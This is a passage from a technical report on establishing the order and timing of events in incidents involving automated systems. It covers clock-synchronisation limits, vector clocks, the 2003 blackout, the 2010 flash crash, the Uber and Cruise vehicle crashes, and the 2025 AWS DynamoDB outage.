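These figures are limits, and errors near them are usually less likely than smaller ones. If the two errors were independent and each was equally likely to fall anywhere within its range, B would have come first in 8 per cent of such cases. That may be enough for an engineer choosing which fault to look into first, but it is weaker evidence in a liability dispute, partly because clock errors are often not independent. Two machines that take their time from the same faulty server will share its error,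 which cancels out when the investigator subtracts one time stamp from the other.

Other evidence can narrow the range. A message cannot arrive before it is sent, so if A is the sending of a message and B is its receipt, the gap in the example is between 0 and 160 milliseconds. If synchronisation logs show that machine 1's clock was 35 milliseconds fast, give or take 5, the investigator can correct its stamp and use 5 milliseconds as the stamp's error. The corrected gap is 95 milliseconds and the combined error is 55, so A came first.

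The same arithmetic applies to the deadline. Suppose one machine recorded the last moment at which an action could have helped, and another recorded the action taking effect 30 milliseconds later. If each clock may be off by up to 50 milliseconds, the action could have been anywhere from 70 milliseconds early to 130 milliseconds late. The investigator should then report that the records do not establish whether the action was late. The investigator can still judge whether the choice was sound, as long as the record shows which inputs the system had.

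Rounding adds to the uncertainty. If both machines cut their time stamps down to whole milliseconds, the true gap can differ from the recorded gap by up to another millisecond. Recording more decimal places removes that problem but doesn't correct a clock that is wrong.

### Order without clocks

Investigators can sometimes establish an order without using the time of day at all. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a relation called *happened-before* using three rules:

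1. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If A happened before B and B happened before C, then A happened before C.

Two events are *concurrent* if the rules place neither before the other. They may have happened an hour apart, but no chain of recorded messages links them, so neither could have influenced the other through those messages.

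Lamport's method gives each process a counter. The process adds one at each event and attaches the number to every message it sends. When a process receives a message, it sets its counter higher than both its current value and the number in the message. If event A happened before event B, A gets the lower number. But a lower number does not prove that A happened before B, because the two events may be concurrent.

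A *vector clock* fixes this by keeping a separate count for each process. When a message arrives, the receiver compares the message's counts with its own, keeps the higher one for each process, and then adds one to the count for itself. One event happened before another exactly when none of its counts is higher than the other's and at least one is lower.

The purchasing agent that relied on an old spending limit is an example. Suppose the finance department's software also received the corrected limit and later sent the agent a budget code. The counts below are for the access system, the agent and the finance software, in that order.

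| Event | Vector clock |
|---|---|
| Access system sends the $20,000 limit to the agent | (1, 0, 0) |
| Agent stores that limit | (1, 1, 0) |
| Access system corrects the limit to $10,000 and notifies finance | (2, 0, 0) |
| Finance software receives the correction | (2, 0, 1) |
| Finance software sends the agent a budget code | (2, 0, 2) |
| Agent receives the budget code | (2, 2, 2) |
| Agent buys $18,000 of hardware under the stored limit | (2, 3, 2) |

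The correction, at (2, 0, 0), happened before the purchase, at (2, 3, 2). The agent's stored limit dates from (1, 0, 0), so the agent was using an out-of-date limit when it bought the hardware. An investigator can prove this even if the clocks on all three machines were wrong. A similar mix-up of versions contributed to the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, where a delayed program replaced a newer network plan with an older one.

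Without the budget code, the purchase would have the vector (1, 2, 0). The correction would have a higher first count and a lower second count, so the two events would be concurrent, and the vectors would not show which came first. The company may have corrected the limit three days before the purchase, which would have given the agent plenty of time to check, or a minute after it, in which case the agent did nothing wrong.

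Vector clocks also do not record durations. They can show that a block reached the processor after the processor had released the money, but the counts would be the same whether the block was 4 milliseconds or 4 hours late. An investigator needs measured time to say how late an action was, or how much faster a queue would have had to be.

The method also misses anything that happens outside the recorded messages. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters a second request on another. The second request can receive the lower number because the computers have no record of the call. The customer who reported a stolen password at 14:00:06 may also have phoned the bank. Unless the bank's staff recorded the call and linked it to the payment, the vectors would not show that the warning came first.

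### Where the stamp goes on

An accurate clock can still produce a misleading record, because a time stamp gives the time at one point in the system and its label may not show which one. Suppose all the clocks in the payment case were perfect, and the block reached the processor at 14:00:01.3, then waited 12.6 seconds in the processor's queue.

| Where the processor applies its stamp | Time in its log | Apparent cause of the delay |
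|---|---|---|
| On arrival at the gateway | 14:00:01.3 | The processor's queue |
| When the block leaves the queue | 14:00:13.9 | The vendor or the network |
| When the account freezes | 14:00:14.0 | Anything after the vendor sent the block |
| When the log entry reaches the disk | 14:00:16.5 | Anything after the vendor sent the block, and the delay looks 2.5 seconds too long |

A programmer could reasonably label either of the first two times "received". If the processor stamps the block after it leaves the queue, the log omits the time spent there, and a delay the processor caused appears to have happened elsewhere. Making the stamp tamper-evident would not help, because nobody has altered it.

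The European Commission's trading regulation requires trading venues and their members to be able to identify the exact point at which they apply a time stamp, and to show that this point stays the same. They must also document the system's design and review it at least once a year. The regulation's preamble recognises that a precise clock is of limited use if the stamp is applied late. It concludes that stricter clock accuracy would not necessarily make records more meaningful for systems such as voice trading, where people agree a trade some time before anyone enters it.

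The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) cover time stamps for the *consolidated tape*, a single feed that will combine trading data from across the EU. A share trade reported through a publishing service can have five time stamps: when the trade took place, when the service received and published the report, and when the tape provider received and published it. An investigator can use the times on either side of each handover to work out which company held the report and for how long.

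The choice of time stamp also affects who has met a deadline. Firms must send the tape provider data on share trades within 50 milliseconds, with some exceptions allowed. The limit runs from the time of the trade if it took place on an exchange, and from when the publishing service receives the report if it took place elsewhere. If an investment firm reported such an off-exchange trade ten minutes late, that would not cause the service to miss its limit, although the public would learn of the trade ten minutes late.

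### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread across parts of the north-eastern United States and Ontario and cut off electricity to about 50 million people. Investigators had to establish which lines and generators had failed first, using records from many companies. According to Robertson and Boston, synchronised records were hard to find, and the investigators needed three months to reconstruct the sequence. Later analysis showed that clocks differed by several minutes between control areas, the regions within which one operator balances supply and demand.

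The last and fastest part of the blackout took about seven minutes. If the clocks in two control areas may differ by several minutes, the ordering rule cannot establish the order of most events from that period across the two areas. It also cannot show whether an operator in one area had time to react to a failure in another. Records from a single device would have been more useful, since they share one clock.

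Investigators can sometimes correct for mismatched clocks afterwards. For example, the loss of a large power line changes the voltage and frequency over a wide area almost at once. If two recorders captured the same disturbance but stamped it three minutes apart, their clocks were about three minutes apart at that moment, and the investigator can shift one record to match the other. This works less well when many failures follow one another quickly, because it is harder to tell whether both recorders captured the same one.

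Some synchronised records did exist. *Performance of "WAMS East 1" in Providing Dynamic Information* describes a measurement network that several utilities had been building in the eastern United States. The network continuously recorded *synchrophasors*, measurements of the strength and timing of the alternating current, taken at many places against a common clock. These records gave investigators background on how the grid as a whole had behaved.

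Bad clocks were probably only part of the reason the work took three months. *Data Management Issues Associated with the August 14, 2003 Blackout Investigation* describes a team drawn from many organisations, which had to manage data from the first days after the blackout through to long-term storage. The team would have had to collect and check all of that data even with perfect clocks. The investigators did arrive at a sequence of events, so the poor clocks seem mainly to have delayed them.

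The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Top notes in *Watching the Grid* that the report recommended time-synchronised data recorders. The report also recommended an independent source of information about the grid, which Top's research pursued by building inexpensive recorders that plug into ordinary wall sockets and send their data over the internet.

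### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Automated trading programs made many of the decisions in that time. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly wrote the preliminary and full findings. The CFTC's index of the official documents, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full findings to 30 September.

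The CFTC and SEC's full findings, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), attribute the crash to a large sell order in a market already under strain, and cover problems with market data in a separate section. ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) summarises one of these problems. For more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange sent out its quotations for 1,665 securities with a delay of 5 to 20 seconds or more. It also sent the same quotations to some customers through private feeds.

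During those minutes, the prices a trading program received through the public feed were behind the current prices on the exchange. This problem differs from the one in 2003 because perfectly synchronised clocks would not have made the late quotations arrive sooner.

Suppose a program bought a share at 2:46:10 because the public feed showed a price of $40. The price on the exchange had fallen to $35 about 15 seconds earlier. A reconstruction from the exchange's own records would make the purchase look like a wrong decision, while one from the feed would show that the decision was sensible but based on old information. If the program also had access to a faster private feed showing $35, the finding would depend on whether the comparison standard required it to use that feed.

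It also matters where the time stamp is applied. If a feed stamps each quotation as it leaves a queue, a price that is 20 seconds old gets a current time stamp, and neither the trading program nor the investigator can detect the delay from that stamp. A stamp applied when the quotation entered the queue would reveal the delay.

It is harder to say whether the slow data helped cause the crash. The feed problems coincided closely with the start of the fall and the recovery. Heavy trading could have overloaded the feeds, but slow feeds could also have led programs to trade on bad prices or stop trading. Since each could have made the other worse, knowing which began first would not fully answer the question.

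### What current clock rules can resolve

Several industries now limit how far a clock may differ from UTC. The table shows how far apart two time stamps must be to prove their order when both clocks are off by the maximum the rule allows. It leaves out rounding.

| Rule | Clocks covered | Permitted error | Gap that proves the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading rules | High-frequency traders and the fastest venues | 100 microseconds | Over 200 microseconds |
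| EU trading rules | Slower electronic venues, publishing services and tape providers | 1 millisecond | Over 2 milliseconds |
| EU trading rules | Voice trading, negotiated trades and quotes that need a human response | 1 second | Over 2 seconds |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Exchanges | 100 microseconds | Over 200 microseconds |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Brokers' electronic systems | 50 milliseconds | Over 100 milliseconds |
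| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Orders handled by hand | 1 second | Over 2 seconds |
| North American power grid | Disturbance recorders | 2 milliseconds | Over 4 milliseconds |

The EU figures come from clock rules that have applied since 2 March 2026 and replaced a 2017 regulation known in the industry as RTS 25. The new rules keep the 100-microsecond limit on clock error for high-frequency traders but require time stamps in steps of 0.1 microseconds, where the old rules allowed steps of 1 microsecond. Finer steps help to order the thousands of events that a single machine may record each second, but they don't help to order events across two firms, because each firm's clock may be off by 100 microseconds, which makes the last three digits meaningless for the comparison.

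For members of a trading venue, the European Commission's new annex also drops the older table's last category, "any other trading activity". The older table, which was still in the handbook of the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, in April 2025, sets a limit of 1 millisecond for that category. The new annex therefore gives no figure for a broker that trades electronically but not at high frequency, and an investigator should ask for that broker's actual clock records rather than assume 1 millisecond.

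ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, proposed further changes to the same regulation in its *MiFIR Review Final Report* (December 2025). It describes the changes as covering the data for a new derivatives tape.

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a US database that follows orders and trades from start to finish, and the flash crash strengthened the case for building it. The figures in the table come from the plan that the SEC approved in 2016, so anyone investigating a recent trade should check them against the plan in force on the day of the trade. The limit for brokers is 50 milliseconds, as in the earlier worked example. Two brokers' limits add up to 100 milliseconds, so if their stamps are 60 milliseconds apart, the clock rule does not guarantee that an investigator can tell which event came first. The sequence is easier to establish when an order goes from a broker to an exchange,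 because those two limits add up to 50.1 milliseconds.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) requires disturbance recorders on the power grid to be within 2 milliseconds of UTC. *Electric Power Applications of Wide Area Time Synchronized Measurements* (Dagle, 2021) gives this as the requirement of standard PRC-002-2. A comparison document from NERC (2014) lists the same limit in the standard that PRC-002-2 was to replace. Later versions have followed, so an investigator should check which one applied at the time of the incident.

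With two such recorders, investigators can order events more than 4 milliseconds apart, which is about a quarter of one cycle of North American alternating current. That is usually enough to show which of two lines failed first, and it is a large improvement on clocks that were several minutes apart in 2003.

Other jobs on the grid need very different clock accuracy. Goldstein (2018), in *Time Synchronization in Electrical Power Transmission and Distribution Systems*, says one to three seconds is enough for the routine measurements that control rooms use. Devices that locate a fault by timing the electrical pulse it sends along a line need clocks accurate to less than about 1.7 microseconds. The pulse travels at nearly the speed of light and covers about 500 metres in that time, so a small clock error would send the repair crew to the wrong place.

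An industry with no rule on clock accuracy can work out the accuracy it needs from its deadlines. The combined error of the two clocks should be much smaller than the margin by which an action is likely to meet or miss its deadline. In the payment case, the block would have had to arrive at least 4 seconds sooner to be in time, so clocks within a tenth of a second of UTC would be accurate enough to show whether it was late. If a machine has to stop within 100 milliseconds and two computers share the work, the same clocks would not be accurate enough, because their combined error could be twice the time available.

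## Crash investigations of automated vehicles

An automated car usually keeps detailed logs of its own crash, including sensor readings, predictions and brake commands. These logs are all on one vehicle, so investigators have less trouble with mismatched clocks than they would with several companies' records. Two crashes show what investigators can learn by applying the tests for wrong and late decisions to such logs. In March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Both cars were controlled by an *automated driving system* (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged.

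### The Tempe log

The official account of the Uber crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates transport accidents to prevent new ones and does not assign blame. Shortly before 10 p.m., a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo, was approaching from her right at about 44 mph. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone.

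| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
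| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started tracking it again. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It therefore treated a woman steadily crossing the road as a series of new objects, each expected to stay still or follow the lane. The software could have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

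At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked. The decision was wrong when it was made, although it looks stale because the plan failed within 0.3 seconds. The plan was sound only if she was standing still, and the positions the software had discarded showed that she was moving.

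The software now registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or for *jerk*, the rate at which braking builds up, above 5 m/s³. Because Uber worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently, the software withheld braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, though it did not alert her. If braking within the limits could not prevent a crash after that second, the software would sound an alert and begin slowing the car gently, rather than brake hard just to make the crash less severe. It did this 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

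### What the one-second delay cost

Removing only the deliberate delay would probably not have saved the pedestrian. The system would still have responded with an alert and a gentle slowdown, because a crash was already unavoidable within the braking limits. Both would have come a second earlier, at 1.2 seconds before impact, but the operator looked up about one second before impact anyway and barely managed to touch the wheel. The earlier alert would have given her only about 0.2 seconds more.

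Braking harder and sooner changes both the force and the timing of the car's response. The calculation below is not the NTSB's, but it applies the standard braking equation, *v*² = *u*² − 2*as*, to the speeds in the NTSB's table. At 1.2 seconds the car was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and the logged speeds put it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² gives an impact speed of √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) = 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph.

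| Braking that starts 1.2 s before impact | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Builds up at 5 m/s³ towards 7 m/s² (the software's limits) | About 35 mph |
| Builds up at 20 m/s³ to 7 m/s² (Uber's jerk limit after the crash) | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| 0.92 g at once, the most the car could average on that road | Stops 1.6 m short |

These figures are rough. The car was already slowing slightly, and allowing for that lowers the 35 mph figure to about 31 mph. Brakes also take a moment to respond, which raises every figure. The calculation keeps the pedestrian at the point of impact, although she would have kept walking. In the 17 mph case, the car arrives 0.4 seconds later than it did in the crash. She would have walked another 0.6 metres in that time at a normal pace, which may not have been enough to get clear.

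The car avoids the crash only in the last row, which assumes brakes that reach full force instantly. So when the software registered the emergency, it was practically too late to avoid hitting her, though there was still a good chance to slow the car substantially first. But full braking that began 0.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed only to about 36 mph.

### A deadline that passed before the emergency

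The same equations give the latest moment at which braking within Uber's limits could have stopped the car before it reached the pedestrian. From 44 mph, braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ to 7 m/s² needs about 41 metres to stop the car, and the car was that far from the pedestrian roughly 2.1 seconds before impact. The software registered the emergency nearly a second after that point, and the deliberate delay began only then.

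At 2.1 seconds before impact, the software's latest prediction was that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. Driving on would have been reasonable if that had been true. But the sensors had been registering the pedestrian's position since 5.6 seconds, and a system that kept those positions would have had several seconds of evidence that something was crossing the road. An attentive driver could have seen the same thing. The decision to keep going was wrong by either standard, and the choice test shows that correcting it would have prevented the crash.

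Correcting the error early would also have avoided the one-second delay, which applied only to emergencies. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 76 metres away and could have stopped with braking of less than 3 m/s², under half the emergency threshold.

Uber's own simulation also shows that slow detection cannot explain the crash. The NTSB reports that Uber replayed the events with software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The newer software detected and correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, braked more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her. The car in the real crash had first detected her more than a second earlier, at 5.6 seconds before impact.

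The simulation alone cannot show which repair made the difference. Uber had changed several things by the time testing resumed: the software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, allowed for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, no longer withheld braking, and could brake harder at short notice. The first two changes probably mattered most, because with four seconds to brake, the old brake limits were ample.

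In Tempe, the car responded late because a run of wrong predictions had used up the time. An investigator who looked only at the last 1.2 seconds would have told Uber to remove the delay. Removing it could have made the impact less severe if Uber had also let the car brake hard when it couldn't prevent a crash, but the car would still have hit the pedestrian.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the crash to the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, rather than to the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak operator supervision, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's lax oversight as contributing factors. This is consistent with the finding about the software, because a correct decision by either the software or the operator would probably have prevented the crash.

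The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It assumed that, to stop in time, the operator had to brake at least 2.1 seconds before impact, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to come to rest. This assumption is cautious, because a car covers less ground while braking than it would at constant speed. At 0.92 g the car needed only about 21 metres to stop, and it was still at least that far from the point of impact until roughly 1.1 seconds before the collision. Even allowing for brake response time, the operator had somewhat longer than the NTSB estimated.

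### Two decisions in San Francisco

The verdicts on the two parts of the Cruise crash differ. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) filed an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with California's utilities regulator and attached a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, having hired both firms. The pedestrian had walked across the robotaxi's lane against a signal and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her back into the robotaxi's path. Exponent measured all times from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

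| Seconds from contact | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | 17.6 |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 m from the point of contact | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
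| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over | Up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent calculated that a brake command at −0.78 seconds would have avoided contact, allowing for the time the brakes take to respond. The software sent the command at −0.25 seconds, 0.53 seconds after that deadline. Braking was the right choice, so at first sight this was a late action.

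The Cruise robotaxi slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit the woman, and braked hard mostly afterwards. Cruise described this more favourably, saying within days that the car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact", according to Axios' *Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans* (2023).

The company's documents show a similar shift toward describing the crash as unavoidable. The body of Exponent's analysis gives the time by which braking would have prevented the collision. Its summary says that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Cruise wrote in a post announcing the findings that its car "unavoidably struck her". An investigator should rely on the calculation, which at least specifies when the car would have had to brake.

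### Was the braking late or wrong?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car's software failed to predict a danger it had enough information to predict, and was not merely slow. The software was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, it had predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But it did not account for how such a collision might affect the car's own lane. Within about a second of the Nissan's impact, it began to lose track of her. When the car finally braked, it was reacting to an unidentified obstacle in its lane rather than to a pedestrian it had been tracking.

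The timings support much of this. The deadline for the brake command fell at the moment the pedestrian landed in the lane. If her landing was the first fact that justified braking, the software had no time to process it, and no system could have met the deadline. The braking would then be neither wrong nor late, as in the case of the reactor whose sensor gave its first reading too late. To call the braking late in the strict sense, an investigator has to show that something before the landing already justified it.

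Two earlier events could have triggered braking. Suppose the software always needs 0.53 seconds to turn a cue into a brake command, as it did after she landed. If it had started when she came off the Nissan, the command would have gone out at −0.64 seconds, 0.14 seconds too late to avoid hitting her. If it had started when the Nissan hit her in the next lane, the command would have gone out at −2.37 seconds, with more than a second and a half to spare.

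Whether the software should have responded to that collision depends on whether it is held to a human or a machine standard. Exponent lists the software's failure to anticipate her entering the lane as a contributing factor, but also argues that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. Koopman objects that the analysis keeps switching between the two standards. A company that advertises faster reactions than a person's is in a weak position to defend its software by citing human reaction time, although a court might accept that defense.

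Koopman's objection therefore holds for avoiding the pedestrian. The braking missed the deadline for that mainly because the software had not treated a struck pedestrian a few feet away as a hazard. But a faster response could have reduced the force of the impact even without better prediction, so "late" is the right word for the braking's effect on severity. Exponent notes that braking at any point between −0.78 and −0.25 seconds could have made the impact less severe, though it did not calculate by how much.

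Koopman also examines an earlier decision. Some five to eight seconds before contact, as the pedestrian first crossed the robotaxi's lane, the car accelerated towards her from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. Its software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. But California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and by that standard accelerating was the wrong decision. A slower approach would have left her path off the Nissan unchanged and put the robotaxi somewhere else, but nobody has shown that it would have prevented the injury.

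### The decision to move off

The second part is much easier to classify. At contact, the software used its most recent tracking data to determine where the car had been hit. The pedestrian was too close to the front of the car for the lidars, the laser sensors that tracked objects, to detect most of her. They detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software concluded that she had hit the side of the car, which it treated as less serious than a frontal impact, so it chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

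The car stopped at 1.78 seconds and moved off 0.05 seconds later. The decision to move was fast, and she would still have been dragged if the car had made it sooner. An emergency stop would have kept the car where it was, so the decision was wrong by any reasonable standard. Cruise's design called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision, and Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

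Under the rule that a system is judged by the information it should have had, it is fair to judge the software by the pedestrian's position, even though the car's lidars could not detect her there. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The software also had a record of a pedestrian nearby who had just disappeared from its tracking.

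A slower decision might have been better here. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within about five seconds, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their approval before moving at all. Waiting a few seconds after a collision would have had little downside, though Cruise had been under pressure for leaving stopped cars in the way of traffic.

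A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, so it had no need to move even to pull over, but its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly. Exponent names the side-impact error as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor, and Cruise wrote in its post that the map error was "not a leading cause". The but-for test does not support this ranking. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed put despite the side-impact error, so correcting either error would have prevented the dragging, as with Halpern's forest fire that needed both the match and the lightning. There may still be a practical reason to prioritize the side-impact error, because on most streets a correct map would not stop the car from moving.

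The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving capability. The software had not recognised that someone was underneath, although the stop could suggest that it had. Without that stop, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet.

### What the records left open

Both logs leave some questions open, even though each came mostly from one vehicle. In Tempe, the software planned the gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator disengaged the system by taking the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the slowdown had started in between. The speed fell about three times as steeply in that interval as in the second before, which suggests that the brakes were working. Whether they were made little difference to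 the outcome, because the interval lasted only 0.18 seconds. In a case that unfolded more slowly, the same uncertainty about whether a command took effect could matter more.

The car in Tempe slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph before the alert because it was approaching a right turn on its planned route. The software planned this slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact. An investigator with the speed trace but not the plans would probably have thought the car was reacting to the pedestrian.

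In the San Francisco crash, it is unclear exactly when the Nissan stopped. Exponent says in one place that it stopped about 0.2 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, and in another that it stopped within about 1.5 seconds of braking, which could mean as late as 0.4 seconds after it did. Koopman points out this 0.6-second spread. "Within" may be loose wording, and the stopping time isn't used to calculate the robotaxi's deadline. But the spread is larger than the 0.53 seconds by which the brake command missed that deadline. If the time when the pedestrian landed were equally uncertain, nobody could tell whether the command was late.

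Exponent also gives times to the hundredth of a second that it took partly from video. It identified the moment she came off the Nissan by eye, and it describes the frame closest to first contact only as within 0.1 seconds of it. With an error of that size, a command that was half a second late would still be late, but the error would account for most of the 0.14 seconds by which a response to her coming off the Nissan would have been too late.

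Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation reconstructed nearly every detail of the crash but could not establish what the remote assistance team saw. Quinn Emanuel learned of two of the team's members only after Cruise had made large job cuts. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Any argument that the car should have waited for remote approval depends on what those staff could have told it, and how soon.

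Cruise also blacked out parts of the Exponent analysis as confidential. The longest redacted passage in the account of the collision falls between the video evidence and the stopping calculation. Based on the layout of the previous chapter, this passage probably explains how the software interpreted the scene in the final seconds. An outsider would need that information to decide how much of the delay came from lost tracking and how much from slow processing.

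### Evidence from the company under investigation

Both reconstructions depend on data from the company whose car crashed. In Tempe, Uber supplied the log and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor data. Investigators could check part of this data because the Volvo's factory-fitted modules had separately recorded the car's movements, and the two records agreed. The modules did not record how Uber's software classified the pedestrian, so the most important columns of the log come from Uber's data alone. Exponent inspected Cruise's robotaxi and reviewed its data frame by frame, using Cruise's software and with help from Cruise's engineers. Exponent states that it cannot guarantee the source material was accurate or complete. Koopman recommends assuming that Cruise's published reports present the most favourable picture possible.

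Simulations need more caution than logs, because the company also chooses what to simulate. Uber had an interest in showing that its new software would have avoided the pedestrian. Volvo had an interest in showing the same of its standard emergency braking, because Uber had disabled it during automated driving to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the car would have hit her. The car avoided her in 17 variations, mostly because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a steady speed.

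An independent test supports Volvo's case. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard car of the same model at a motorised dummy with a bicycle on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB cites outside tests of Volvo's braking system but none of Uber's software, so Uber's result is weaker evidence, though it agrees with the calculation of how much room the car had four seconds before impact.

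Cruise made a comparable claim about its repair when it recalled all 950 of its cars, telling regulators that the updated software would keep them stationary in a similar incident (Fortune, 2023). This is plausible for the dragging, since the software only has to keep the car stopped, but it doesn't establish whether the car would have braked earlier.

Reconstructing one crash can establish that a particular change would have prevented it, but not how often the same fault will recur. Cruise tried to estimate this for its collision detection by searching its driving history and running simulations for about three weeks. In a recall document published by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened.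 The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39 per cent at the higher rate and about 5 per cent at the lower rate. The crash fits the higher rate better, but it is poor evidence for either because it is a single event and it prompted the estimate.

Investigators also can't tell from one crash what problems a repair will cause on other trips. Uber had delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms, and its fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The log of the fatal trip doesn't show how many needless emergency stops the delay may have prevented on other trips. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, while the car in Tempe had been travelling at 44 mph.

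## Incidents in cloud automation and AI agents

The Tempe and San Francisco investigators worked mostly from one vehicle's records. In a cloud service, many programs change the same data at once, and each keeps its own log. On 19 and 20 October 2025, two copies of a conventional, rule-based automation program interfered with each other and disrupted most of the services that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs in Northern Virginia.

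### A plan that went out of date

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into machines' numerical addresses. The right addresses change constantly as AWS adds and repairs equipment, so software updates them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components of this software. A *Planner* regularly writes a new plan for dividing traffic. Three *Enactors*, in separate locations so that one failure can't stop them all, each pick up the latest plan and apply it to DynamoDB's addresses one after another.

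Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, later explained the failure in a talk, and Kazuya published a machine-generated transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The table follows AWS's written summary, but the plan numbers in the table are invented, as were those in Howard's talk.

| Step | What happened | Plan in force at DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A checks that plan 110 is newer than the last plan applied | 109 |
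| 2 | A is held up, while the Planner writes many newer plans | 109, then newer plans |
| 3 | Enactor B applies plan 145 | 145 |
| 4 | B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| 5 | A applies plan 110 | 110 |
| 6 | B's clean-up deletes plan 110 | None |

The delay at step 2 came from a lock that lets only one Enactor at a time change an address. An Enactor that fails to get the lock waits and tries again. These failures are normally spread evenly across the three Enactors, but this time one failed several times in a row and fell far behind.

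After step 6, lookups of DynamoDB's main address returned an empty answer. The automation couldn't repair this because each update also saved a pointer to the current plan, so that operators could go back to it. There was no current plan, so that step failed and caused the whole update to fail. Engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

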